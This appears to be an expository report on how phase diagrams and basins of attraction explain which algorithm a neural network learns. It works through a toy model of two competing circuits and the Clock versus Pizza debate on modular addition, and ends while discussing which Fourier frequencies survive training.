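# Phase diagrams and basins of attraction as explanations of which algorithm a training run reaches

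## What phase diagrams and basins of attraction say about training

Phase diagrams and basins of attraction are two ways of explaining why neural networks that learn the same task end up doing it by different methods. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the function does some task well. Researchers who take trained networks apart sometimes find that two equally accurate ones compute their answers with different algorithms. The part of the weights that carries out an algorithm is called a circuit. The two networks may differ in something the trainers changed on purpose, such as size, or only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

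Phase diagrams and basins of attraction try to explain such a difference by looking across many possible training runs rather than following a single run from start to finish. A phase diagram has training conditions along its axes and shows which algorithm turns up under each combination of them. The name comes from physics and chemistry, where such a diagram shows the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or vapour. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at one particular result. The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of anything whose next state follows from its present state by a rule.

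### Training as a repeated update

The standard training method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and makes one small correction over and over. Write θ(t) for the full list of weights after t corrections, and L for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training data. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

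θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step is slow, so engineers usually estimate it from a small random batch of examples. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, write this batch method as a rule that turns the current weights into the next ones. The learning rate and batch size are hyperparameters of that rule, meaning settings engineers choose before training starts.

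The recipe is everything that stays the same from seed to seed: the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the exact update rule) and the hyperparameters. The seed determines the initial weights and the contents and order of the training batches. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, Weinmann and Klopotek (2026) used one seed for the weights and another for the batches. By varying each seed separately, they could estimate how much each source of chance contributed to the differences between runs.

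*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) collects the batch order and every other random influence during training into one symbol, ξ. When ξ is fixed, the final weights depend only on the initial weights. Training is then a deterministic dynamical system, so the concepts of attractors and basins apply to it.

### Attractors, basins and maps of conditions

An attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays near. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble. In training, the attractor of interest is nearly always a set, because many weight settings compute the same thing. For example, swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's output. Here, "the run reached A" means that its final weights are in the set that carries out algorithm A. This is looser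 than the mathematical definition, and it requires someone to have analysed the network well enough to recognise A.

The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it, and a basin boundary separates one basin from the next. A bifurcation occurs when a setting changes smoothly and, at some value, an attractor appears, disappears or stops attracting.

The literature uses "basin" and "phase diagram" inconsistently. Kwok and colleagues use "loss basin" for a region of low loss in which a straight line can join any two points without the loss rising along the way. This describes where a run ends, whereas a basin of attraction is a set of starting points. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses "phase diagram" for what this report calls a map of basins: a map of initial states, with one region marked for the initializations from which the network never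 solves the task.

A phase diagram of training has recipes on its axes, and choosing the axes takes work. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, began with three hyperparameters of a simple network: a factor that scales its output, and the typical initial size of the weights in each of its two layers. They required recipes at the same point on the map to train alike apart from speed. Rescaling the equations reduced the three hyperparameters to two coordinates. The resulting map has a "linear" region, where the input weights hardly move relative to their initial size, and a "condensed" region, where they move very far and the active neurons line up along a few directions. A critical border separates the two.

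Those regions are styles of training, not algorithms. The borders between them are sharp only for infinitely wide networks, just as a physical phase transition is sharp only for infinitely many particles, so some blur is likely at the borders on any map of real, finite networks.

### Two circuits, worked through

The following example is an illustration and not a measurement of any network. Suppose that a network contains two circuits, either of which could do the task, and that training changes their strengths a and b at the rates

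a′ = a(r − a − 2b)

b′ = b(s − b − 2a)

Here r and s are the circuits' growth rates while both are still weak. The term −a makes the first circuit level off, at strength r if it were alone. The term −2b slows the first circuit's growth as the second gets stronger, because the more of the loss one circuit has removed, the less error remains to drive the other's growth.

Ecologists use equations of this form for species that share a food supply. In the textbook case that *Critical Slowing Down along the Separatrix of Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition* (2022) describes, a field ends up with only rabbits or only sheep, depending on how many of each it starts with. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared representations inside a network to competing species, although a simpler, linear equation worked better for them than the ecologists' equation.

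The equations are also closer to gradient descent than they look. Let each strength be the square of a single weight, a = x² and b = y². Then for very small steps they are exactly gradient descent on the loss

L = (a² + b² + 4ab − 2ra − 2sb)/8

plus any constant.

When r = s = 1, both rates are zero at four points, and training stops if it reaches one of them. The point (0, 0) repels. At (1, 0), the bracket for the second circuit equals 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, so a small amount of that circuit decays. This point is therefore an attractor, and by symmetry so is (0, 1). At (1/3, 1/3), the two circuits balance. A disturbance that keeps them equal fades, but one that puts either ahead grows. This point is a saddle, meaning that it attracts along one direction and repels along another.

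From the two equations, the logarithm of a/b changes at the rate (r − s) + (a − b). When r = s, this rate is a − b, so the stronger circuit extends its relative lead and no run crosses the line a = b. That line is therefore the basin boundary, and a small difference in initial strengths can decide which circuit the finished network uses. In a run that starts at (0.02, 0.01), both circuits grow at first. The second peaks when 2a + b reaches 1 and then shrinks to nothing, while the first grows to full strength, so the run ends at (1, 0). A run that starts at (0.01, 0.02) ends at (0, 1).

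All of this depends on the number 2. If it were 1/2, every run that starts with some of each circuit would settle at the same blend, (2/3, 2/3), whatever the seed. In general, two rival outcomes require each competitor to hold back the other more than it holds back itself (*Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations*, 2019). We would need to show that a real network meets this condition.

If the recipe changes slightly, so that r = 1.2 while s stays at 1, the first circuit gains on the second throughout early growth. The saddle moves to about (0.27, 0.47), and the boundary bends away from the diagonal. A run from (0.01, 0.02), which used to end in the second circuit, now ends in the first. If a starts at 0.01, the second circuit has to start at about 0.028 or more for the run to end in it.

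Suppose next that we draw each run's two initial strengths independently and uniformly between 0 and 0.02. Half of the runs end in each circuit at r = 1, while about 85% end in the first at r = 1.2.

| r (with s = 1) | Attractors | Share of runs that end in the first circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | second circuit only | 0% |
| 1 | both | 50% |
| 1.2 | both | about 85% |
| 2.5 | first circuit only | 100% |

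Both attractors exist only while r/s lies between 1/2 and 2. The upper limit arises because, near the point (0, s), a small amount of the first circuit grows at the rate r − 2s. Once r exceeds 2s, that rate is positive and the second circuit can no longer stop the first from growing. *Adaptive dynamics of nonlocal competition models with heterogeneous resources* (2025) states the rule for competition of any strength. As r/s rises towards 2, the saddle gradually moves towards (0, s), and the basin of that attractor narrows. *Nucleation beyond Equilibrium* (2026) describes the same effect in competing species. Just before the bifurcation, the attractor about to lose stability is still stable against infinitesimal disturbances, but a small push is enough to move the system out of its basin.

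So the phase diagram of this toy network is a line marked off at 1/2 and at 2. Below 1/2 and above 2, the recipe alone tells you which circuit you will get. Between them it does not, and a map that printed one name at each point would hide the fact that both circuits occur there. What the recipe does settle in the middle stretch is where the boundary runs. The initial weights then put a run on one side of it or the other. The outcome distribution, meaning the share of runs that end in each algorithm, is the probability that the random initialization gives to each basin:

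share of A = probability that θ(0) lies in the basin of A

The formula shows that a change of recipe can alter the shares either by moving the boundary, as raising r did, or by changing where runs start. If r stays at 1.2 but the initial strengths are drawn from a range ten times smaller, the first circuit's share rises from about 85% to about 91%, because the faster circuit has more time to outgrow the slower one before the two interfere with each other. Training need not reach the lowest-loss solution. At r = 1.2 the first circuit has the lower loss, yet with the original range about 15% of runs settle in the second.

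### How chance enters a real run

In the toy network, the seed sets only the starting point. In a real network, it also sets the order of the data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares models that differ only in their initial weights with models that differ only in data order. Neither difference affected accuracy on inputs like those used in training (in-distribution). On inputs of a different kind (out-of-distribution), both changed accuracy by similar amounts, often by ten percentage points or more and in the most extreme cases by over ninety.

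The effects of the two sources of randomness also don't simply add up. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports on repeated trainings of an image generator, scored by the quality of its pictures. Varying only the initial weights reproduced about 67% of the usual spread between seeds, and varying only the random noise that training adds at each step reproduced about 77%. The same initial weights could rank among the three best under one combination of data order and noise and among the three worst under another. This is only indirect evidence about which algorithm a run reaches, because the study measured picture quality, but it counts against predicting a run's outcome from its initial weights alone.

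Strictly, a network has a basin of A for each fixed order of the data. If the order is random, each starting point has a probability of reaching A. That probability should be close to 0 or 1 deep inside a basin and in between near a boundary, where a few batches can move the run across it.

In the toy network, most starting points are far enough from the boundary between basins that a tiny change makes no difference. The experiments of Kwok and colleagues suggest that real training is more sensitive. They trained a network up to some moment, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies on identical batches. Early in training, altering a single weight reliably made the two copies end in different loss basins, but the effect faded quickly as training went on. Different loss basins may still hold the same algorithm, so this does not show that one weight decides which algorithm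 a network learns. It is evidence against a picture of two large basins with one clean boundary between them. Ly and Gong go further, arguing that the basins of real networks can be intermixed at every scale.

### What there is to explain

Philosophers of science distinguish constitutive explanations, which describe how something works inside, from etiological ones, which describe how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) traces the distinction to Wesley Salmon and illustrates it with a balloon. The balloon expanded because its temperature rose (etiological), and a heated balloon expands because the molecules inside move faster and strike the skin harder (constitutive). The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives an example closer to neural networks, asking how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives (etiological)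 and how human beings encode such memories (constitutive). Finding the circuit inside a trained network explains how the network works, whereas phase diagrams and basins of attraction bear on how training led to that circuit. An etiological explanation can leave out the intermediate steps, since smoking explains a case of lung cancer even for someone who cannot describe how it caused the disease.

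"How did it come about?" is still too vague when seeds diverge, because it runs together three questions that need different evidence.

In the toy network, this run reached A and not B because it started with a greater than b. This explanation concerns one seed, and it would be just as good if no other run had taken place.

Explaining why this recipe reaches A in a given share of runs requires the whole distribution of possible starting points and the position of the boundary among them. A single starting point can't explain it. Someone could know that the share is 85%, and why, without being able to say whether the next run will reach A.

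Changing the recipe can change that share by moving the boundary between basins or by moving the starting points, and comparing the outcome distributions of two recipes can help show which one moved. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (2026) provides a clear case, although its outcomes are families of orbits and not algorithms. The experimenters trained networks to find repeating paths for three bodies under gravity, with 100 seeds per recipe, and changed only the example orbit that served as training data. With a Lagrange orbit as the example, 71% of runs found Lagrange orbits and 12% found orbits of a family known as BHH. With a BHH orbit as the example, 38% found Lagrange orbits and 28% found BHH orbits. Both recipes used the same initialization scheme, so the starting points cannot account for the shift, and the new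 data must have changed the basins. The networks were not simply imitating the example, since 55% of the runs with BHH data converged to a different family.

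## How attention rate and width select Clock or Pizza in modular addition

Grokking is the sudden improvement that some networks show on unseen examples long after they have fitted their training data. Ziming Liu and colleagues drew phase diagrams of it in 2022. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a network that had grokked modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face, leaving only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. The network placed numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this method the Clock, found another that they called the Pizza, and mapped the conditions under which each one appears.

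The regions on this map seemed to represent different algorithms, rather than styles of training as on Luo and colleagues' map. Other researchers later questioned this interpretation after re-examining the networks on both sides of the boundary.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. Each network turns each input number into a list of learned values, called its embedding. An attention step then mixes the two embeddings, using weights that the network computes from the inputs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) multiplies the result by trained weights, replaces every negative value with zero (ReLU), and multiplies by a second set of trained weights. The network then outputs a score, or logit, for each possible answer c, and its answer is the c with the highest logit.

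Both algorithms begin by placing the number a on a circle at the angle w·a. Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1 this is an ordinary clock face, with 30 degrees between neighbours. The logits are then

Clock: Q(a, b, c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: Q(a, b, c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas contain a cosine that is largest at the right answer. The Pizza formula multiplies this cosine by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

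To compute 8 + 6 modulo 12, both algorithms place the numbers on a circle, with 8 at 240 degrees and 6 at 180 degrees. The Clock adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60 degrees, the position of 2. The Pizza averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 210 degrees, 0.866 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling 210 gives 420, so the Pizza also outputs 2.

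It has to double the angle because pairs with the same sum can have midpoints on opposite sides of the centre. For example, 1 + 1 is also 2, but its midpoint is at 30 degrees, directly opposite 210. Doubling sends both angles to 60 degrees. All the midpoints for one answer lie along a line through the centre, and the area nearest that line looks like two opposite pizza slices.

| Sum modulo 12 | Angles | Clock's total | Direction and length of midpoint | Doubled direction |
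|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 60°, so 2 | 210°, 0.866 | 60°, so 2 |
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60°, so 2 | 30°, 1 | 60°, so 2 |
| 8 + 2 | 240°, 60° | 300°, so 10 | none, 0 | none |

The Pizza algorithm fails in the last row. The numbers 8 and 2 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction, and all twelve logits are zero. The pairs (7, 1) and (9, 3) have the same midpoint even though their sums differ. When p is odd, as 59 is, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is still so close to the centre that small errors can obscure its direction.

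Why would a network end up with the method that has a hole in it? Zhong and colleagues point to the operations each one needs. To add angles, the Clock has to multiply something that depends on a by something that depends on b, as in

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

Attention can multiply two quantities that depend on the inputs, since its mixing weights and the values they multiply both depend on them. The Pizza needs only an average and some absolute values, and an MLP can easily compute absolute values because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Absolute values can also roughly double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 + 6 modulo 12, the simplest circuit of this kind that Zhong and colleagues write down gives about 63 degrees instead of 60, which is still closest to the correct answer, 2.

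Real networks make up for this failure by using several circles at once, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle of their example Pizza network and deleted the rest of its embedding, accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%, and to zero for certain differences between a and b.

They also found extra circles, at twice the frequency of the main ones, which they called accompanying pizzas. An accompanying pizza contributes

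−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

For 8 and 2, the first factor is −cos 180°, which is 1, so the extra circle gives full support to the right answer, 10, where the main circle gives none. The extra circle hardly mattered in the example network by the end of training, because accuracy was still 99.7% without the accompanying pizzas.

### Measuring which algorithm a network has

Zhong and colleagues worked out their tests on two example networks. Model A has constant attention, meaning that the mixing weights are the same for all inputs, and Model B has standard attention. (One sentence in their paper swaps the labels. Model A is the Pizza.)

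Their first measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to the two inputs. For a triple (a, b, c), they compute the gradient of Q(a, b, c) with respect to the embedding of a, and again with respect to the embedding of b. They then take the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient symmetricity is the average over 100 random triples:

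s = average of sim(∂Q/∂E_a, ∂Q/∂E_b)

A pure Pizza scores 1 because it uses only the sum of the embeddings. In the Clock's formula, the angle between the two gradients is w(a − b), so a pure Clock averages zero over all pairs.

Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. Group the input pairs by the difference d = b − a, and write std for the standard deviation:

q = (average over d of the std within group d) / (std over all pairs)

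In a pure Pizza, every pair in a group has the same correct logit, so q is 0. In a pure Clock, q is undefined because all the correct logits equal 1, which makes both the numerator and the denominator zero. In a real Clock network, q measures whether the network's imperfections depend on the distance between the inputs.

| | Model A | Model B | Pure Pizza | Pure Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% | 100% | 0% |
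| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0 | undefined |

Zhong and colleagues treat a q from 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizzas and one from 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clocks. When the measurements disagree, they treat a low q as decisive evidence of a Pizza and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a Clock. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% is far from a Pizza's, but it doesn't match a pure Clock's either.

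Another test is to fit the two formulas to the logits directly. On single circles of Model A, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 75% is little evidence of a Clock, because each formula explains 81% of the other's variance, as Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. A good fit to one formula is therefore evidence for that algorithm only when the other formula fits clearly worse.

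### Turning attention up and down

To get from Model A to Model B by small steps, Zhong and colleagues introduced a hyperparameter α, the attention rate. Let M be the matrix of mixing weights that the network computes and J a matrix of ones. The network uses

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Suppose standard attention gives one number a weight of 0.9 and the other 0.1. At α = 1/2, the weights become 0.95 and 0.55. At α = 0, both weights are 1 whatever the inputs, so attention can no longer multiply one input by the other.

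They ran three sweeps:

- one-layer transformers of width 128 (the number of values in an embedding), with α drawn at random between 0 and 1;
- one-layer transformers with α drawn the same way and the width drawn between 32 and 512, evenly on a logarithmic scale;
- transformers of two to four layers at width 128, again with random α.

Each network trained for 20,000 passes over 80% of the 3,481 possible sums. Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority of runs that did not reach 100% accuracy on the remaining 20%. Every run on the map therefore solves the task, and we can distinguish the runs only by looking inside the networks.

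At width 128, runs shift from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increases. In wider networks the shift happens at a higher attention rate, and the border between the two regions rises almost linearly with width. To place the border, Zhong and colleagues labelled runs by whether gradient symmetricity exceeded 98% and whether distance irrelevance was below 0.6, then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the line that best separates two labels. Ordinary logistic regression gives a straight line whatever the data look like, so the fit alone is not evidence that the border is straight, and the direction of the slope is more informative.

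*The Clock and the Pizza* explains the choice of algorithm by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers. A high attention rate lets the network multiply, which favours the Clock. Extra width makes the linear layers more capable but leaves each attention weight a single number, so it favours the Pizza.

This explanation came after the results, but the phase diagram also led to a prediction. If the border keeps rising with width, a wide enough network should be able to learn the Pizza even with attention fully on (α = 1). Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at this setting, and after several tries they got one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which make it a Pizza by both measurements. The shift between Pizza and Clock also persisted under three changes to the set-up: a smoother replacement for ReLU, separate embeddings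 for the two inputs, and an added equals sign.

Results from networks without attention challenge the idea that attention produces Clocks. Zhong and colleagues trained some that added the two embeddings before the first layer and one kind that concatenated them, or placed them side by side. The concatenating networks were less often circular, but they tended to have very high distance irrelevance, as a Clock does. Sager and colleagues also used attention-free networks with concatenated inputs, measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990, and ruled out the Pizza with their checks. So whether the MLP receives the two numbers separately or already added together may matter more than whether the network has attention. With constant attention, the MLP receives mostly the sum.

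### What the map leaves out

The map covers only runs whose embeddings form circles. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score called circularity, which is 100% when the four main components of the embedding are perfect cosine waves. They kept runs that scored at least 99.5%, which were 34.31% of runs with one-layer transformers, 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

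The other networks also solve the task. Some of their embeddings form lines and others form twisted three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms these networks use for later study. The map therefore shows the Pizza's share among circular runs, not among all runs of a recipe. If a recipe produced 20 Pizzas, 10 Clocks and 70 networks of unknown type, the map would still show that recipe in a Pizza region.

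The map also can't show the distribution of outcomes at any single setting. The sweeps drew the attention rate α from a continuous range, so practically no two runs share a setting, and each dot represents one run. If a Pizza and a Clock lie side by side near the border, they differ slightly in attention rate and also in initial weights, and the plot can't separate the effects of the two. Batch order can't explain the difference, because every training step used all the training data.

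The wide network at full attention is the closest thing to a repeated recipe. The phrase "several tries" suggests that one recipe can give more than one result, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how many tries they made or what the other tries produced.

A run near the border may not end up as purely Clock or purely Pizza. Zhong and colleagues call the transition sharp in their introduction, but later they describe a continuous change and propose that some networks are hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. In the toy network of two competing circuits, every seed ended in a blend when each circuit inhibited itself more than it inhibited its rival. If something similar holds here, Clock and Pizza don't have separate basins, and training leads to one outcome whose mix of the two changes with the settings. A direct test would be to train a few hundred seeds of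 one recipe at the border and see whether distance irrelevance is bimodal, with its values in two clusters and few in between.

Which algorithm a network appears to use also depends on the stage of training. Zhong and colleagues followed one network with full attention and saw a Pizza-like pattern early on that gradually disappeared. Someone who stopped that run early might have classified it as Pizza.

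### The case that there is only one algorithm

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

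A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but circles can group its numbers in a similar way. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. On the circle of frequency 17, neighbouring numbers are 7 apart, because 17 × 7 = 119 is 1 more than twice 59. Neighbours are 20 apart on the circle of frequency 3 and 4 apart on the circle of frequency 44. A neuron tuned to frequency 17 responds to a run of numbers spaced 7 apart, such as 3, 10, 17 and 24. McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset.

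Each circle narrows down the answer, and together they identify it. A candidate that is wrong by 7 sits only 6 degrees from the right answer on the first circle and scores nearly as well there, but it is about 128 and 79 degrees off on the other two. With three equally weighted Clock logits added together, the right answer gets 3 and this candidate gets about 0.56. McCracken and colleagues prove that randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a reasonable margin if their number is proportional to the logarithm of p. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in both Clock and Pizza architectures.

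The theory rests on what they call simple neurons. Before ReLU, a simple neuron computes a wave in a plus a wave in b:

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

Here φ and ψ are phases, which set where each wave peaks. McCracken and colleagues found that this form fits first-layer neurons very well across architectures, depths and hyperparameters. They also needed waves in a + b to fit neurons in the deeper layers of transformers.

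In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, turned this into a theorem about Clocks and Pizzas. Suppose that in every neuron of one frequency the two phases are equal. Expanding the cosines gives

N(a, b) = (cos wa + cos wb)·cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)·sin φ

The two brackets are the same for all these neurons, and only φ varies. So the group carries just two quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. Plotted for all inputs, they fill a disc. If the phases are not equal, the group carries four quantities, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which trace a torus, the surface of a doughnut. No group of simple neurons can produce the Clock's circle, because its coordinates, cos(wa + wb) and sin(wa + wb), require products of these four quantities.

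The argument is mathematically straightforward, but it counts against the Clock only if real first-layer neurons are simple, since assuming simple neurons already rules out products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that a few neurons in networks with full attention respond directly to a + b, but they conclude that the form of multiplication attention provides is too weak to convert the whole layer.

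Their most striking evidence comes from the original trained Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues published. They took one group of same-frequency neurons from each network. In both groups, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and both groups formed the disc. The Clock's neurons also responded most strongly when a was close to b, even though Zhong and colleagues had taken dependence on that distance as the mark of a Pizza.

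This does not necessarily contradict Model B's low gradient symmetricity. The disc describes what the neurons compute on actual inputs, whereas a gradient describes how a logit would respond to small changes in an embedding, including changes that no actual input produces. Two networks can therefore agree on every actual input and still have different gradients.

### Statistics over many networks

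A result from two networks could be due to chance, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more, using four architectures. The paper gives the total both as 703 networks and as 703 of each architecture. Two of the architectures were transformers, one with constant attention and one with full attention. The other two were MLPs, one that adds its embeddings and one that concatenates them. For every neuron, the researchers recorded the input pair (a, b) that produced the strongest response. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this peak falls where a = b.

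The peaks cluster tightly around a = b in the transformers and the adding MLP, but spread widely in the concatenating MLP. The maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical, was about 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.17 to 0.20 between either kind and the concatenating MLP. The transformers' distributions are very similar, but the difference between them is statistically significant.

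They also trained 100 seeds of each model with one, two and three layers, and tested the shapes by counting their holes. The first layer's shape was usually a disc in the transformers and the adding MLP, and a torus in the concatenating MLP.

When the same researchers recomputed Zhong and colleagues' measurements, the results were less unified. Networks with full attention ranged widely on both measurements, and neither always separated them from networks with constant attention. Yet the distance between the two groups' distributions was about 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe these distances as small, but in their own table they label the 0.78 a "very strong difference". The table's description is better, because the distributions shift when attention changes, even though the measurements classify single networks poorly.

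These experiments cover only the two ends of the attention scale, so they don't revise the phase diagram either. The two kinds of transformer also trained under different settings. With full attention, the learning rate was three times as high and the weight decay (the penalty on large weights) was 25 times as strong. Zhong and colleagues had kept both settings fixed across the whole phase diagram.

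### How a Pizza's output comes to look like a Clock's

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied transformers with constant attention, where the Pizza should be at home, and worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each neuron has a main frequency and responds to the direction of the midpoint with some phase φ. On its output side, the same neuron raises and lowers the logits in a wave whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

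∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w(a + b − c))

The neurons take in half the summed angle and together produce the full angle. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the main network that Yip and colleagues analysed, the error of this estimate was between 3% and 5%. They then trained 151 networks with different seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles in those 100 networks.

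The results so far support the Pizza algorithm, but the main network's full output looks much like a Clock's. When they fitted the two logit formulas to that output, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula 86%. A pure Clock would score 81% on the Pizza formula.

Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, weaker frequency in most neurons, twice the main one. Apart from a constant, its contribution to the logits is

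−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the same formula as for the accompanying pizza. The Pizza's own factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, runs from 0 to 1 depending on the distance between the inputs. In a rough calculation, adding half a unit of the second term narrows the range of the combined factor to between 0.5 and 0.75. This removes most of the dependence on distance, and so most of the difference between the Pizza's logits and the Clock's. When Yip and colleagues looked only at the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the fits reversed, to 99% for the Pizza and 85% for the Clock.

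In Model A the accompanying pizzas hardly mattered, and Zhong and colleagues guessed that weight decay had pruned them. They set weight decay to 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If the guess is right, weight decay is another axis along which a Pizza can become Clock-like, though neither group tested that.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reconcile these findings in a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They write that both kinds of transformer have Pizza-type neurons in the first layer and Clock-type interactions in later layers and in the logits. On that view, Clock and Pizza are successive stages of one computation, so a network can use both.

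### How finely to tell algorithms apart

McCracken and colleagues leave open whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm or different ones. They call their remainder scheme a template and compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. They grant that "very different pizza or clock circuits" may implement the template.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) argues that whether two networks share an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting and two by counting. They made 100 networks from each program, all at least 96% accurate, and scored pairs of programs by how hard it is to tell their networks' internal states apart. The score averaged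 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Sameness is therefore a matter of degree, since two sorting programs can differ in their steps and still be much closer to each other than to a counting program.

Whether there is a difference between Clock and Pizza to explain depends on the level at which we define an algorithm. If the remainder scheme is the algorithm, Clock and Pizza networks use the same one, and the border on the phase diagram doesn't separate different algorithms. If discs and tori count as different algorithms, the main division is between networks that add their embeddings and networks that concatenate them, and attention rate matters much less. Zhong and colleagues' measurements make finer distinctions, and at that level attention rate and width clearly make a difference, whether or not a fitted border explains it.

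Training runs that reach the same algorithm can still differ in how many neurons they use. Sager and colleagues changed the learning rule, which determines how training assigns corrections to neurons and turns them into weight updates, and by their checks the algorithm stayed the same. With one standard rule, the computation used the equivalent of 154 of the first layer's 256 neurons. When they equalized the size of the corrections across neurons, it used the equivalent of 254. This number varied a lot between learning rules and little between seeds, so one could also draw a phase diagram of circuit size. Such a diagram would be useful because the spread-out circuits were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons, while the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

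Basins of attraction have the same problem, because which starting points belong to the Pizza basin depends on how Pizza is defined. A run that ends with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is a Clock by Zhong and colleagues' typical ranges, but it falls on the Pizza side of the 0.6 cutoff in their border fit. Moving the cutoff below 0.5 would put the run's starting point in the Clock basin, although nothing about the run would have changed. The choice of cutoff would be harmless only if hardly any runs ended with values between the plausible cutoffs.

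## Which frequencies and which induction heads win inside a network

Zhong and colleagues could tell Clocks from Pizzas only by analysing trained networks, and later researchers disagreed about what the labels meant. The circles are easier to follow because each frequency has a mathematical definition that applies to any embedding, even a random one. Researchers can therefore measure every candidate circle before training starts and track which ones grow. They can do the same with induction heads, which are circuits that copy patterns from earlier in a text.

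A network that adds with frequencies 3, 15 and 17 may use the same algorithm as one that adds with 5, 12 and 20. The frequencies a network learns depend on the seed, and we can compare each run's starting point with the frequencies it ends up with.

### Three to five survivors out of 29

With p = 59 there are 29 different circles, because frequencies k and 59 − k give the same one. Ding and colleagues trained networks that place the two embeddings side by side and pass them to an MLP. To measure the circles, they took the Fourier transform of the embedding, which splits it into waves of different frequencies:

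F_k = sum over n of E_n · e^(−2πikn/p)

Here E_n is the embedding of the number n, and the squared length of F_k is the signal of frequency k. In a random embedding, all 29 signals are similar in size. By the end of training, three to five are usually large and the rest have shrunk almost to zero.

To find out what the surviving frequencies had in common, Ding and colleagues drew 10 initial embeddings and ran 50 trials with each, randomly redrawing the MLP weights and the data every time. A frequency's survival rate is the share of those 50 trials in which it survived. The correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85, though some frequencies with a strong initial signal died out. Because the survival rate is an average over 50 trials, initial signal predicts the result of any single trial less well.

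This is still compatible with basins of attraction. A run's starting point includes all its initial weights, and the signal of one frequency summarizes only a few of them. Two runs can begin with the same embedding but lie in different basins because their MLP weights differ. If we know only the embedding, we can give only the probability that a run lies in a particular basin.

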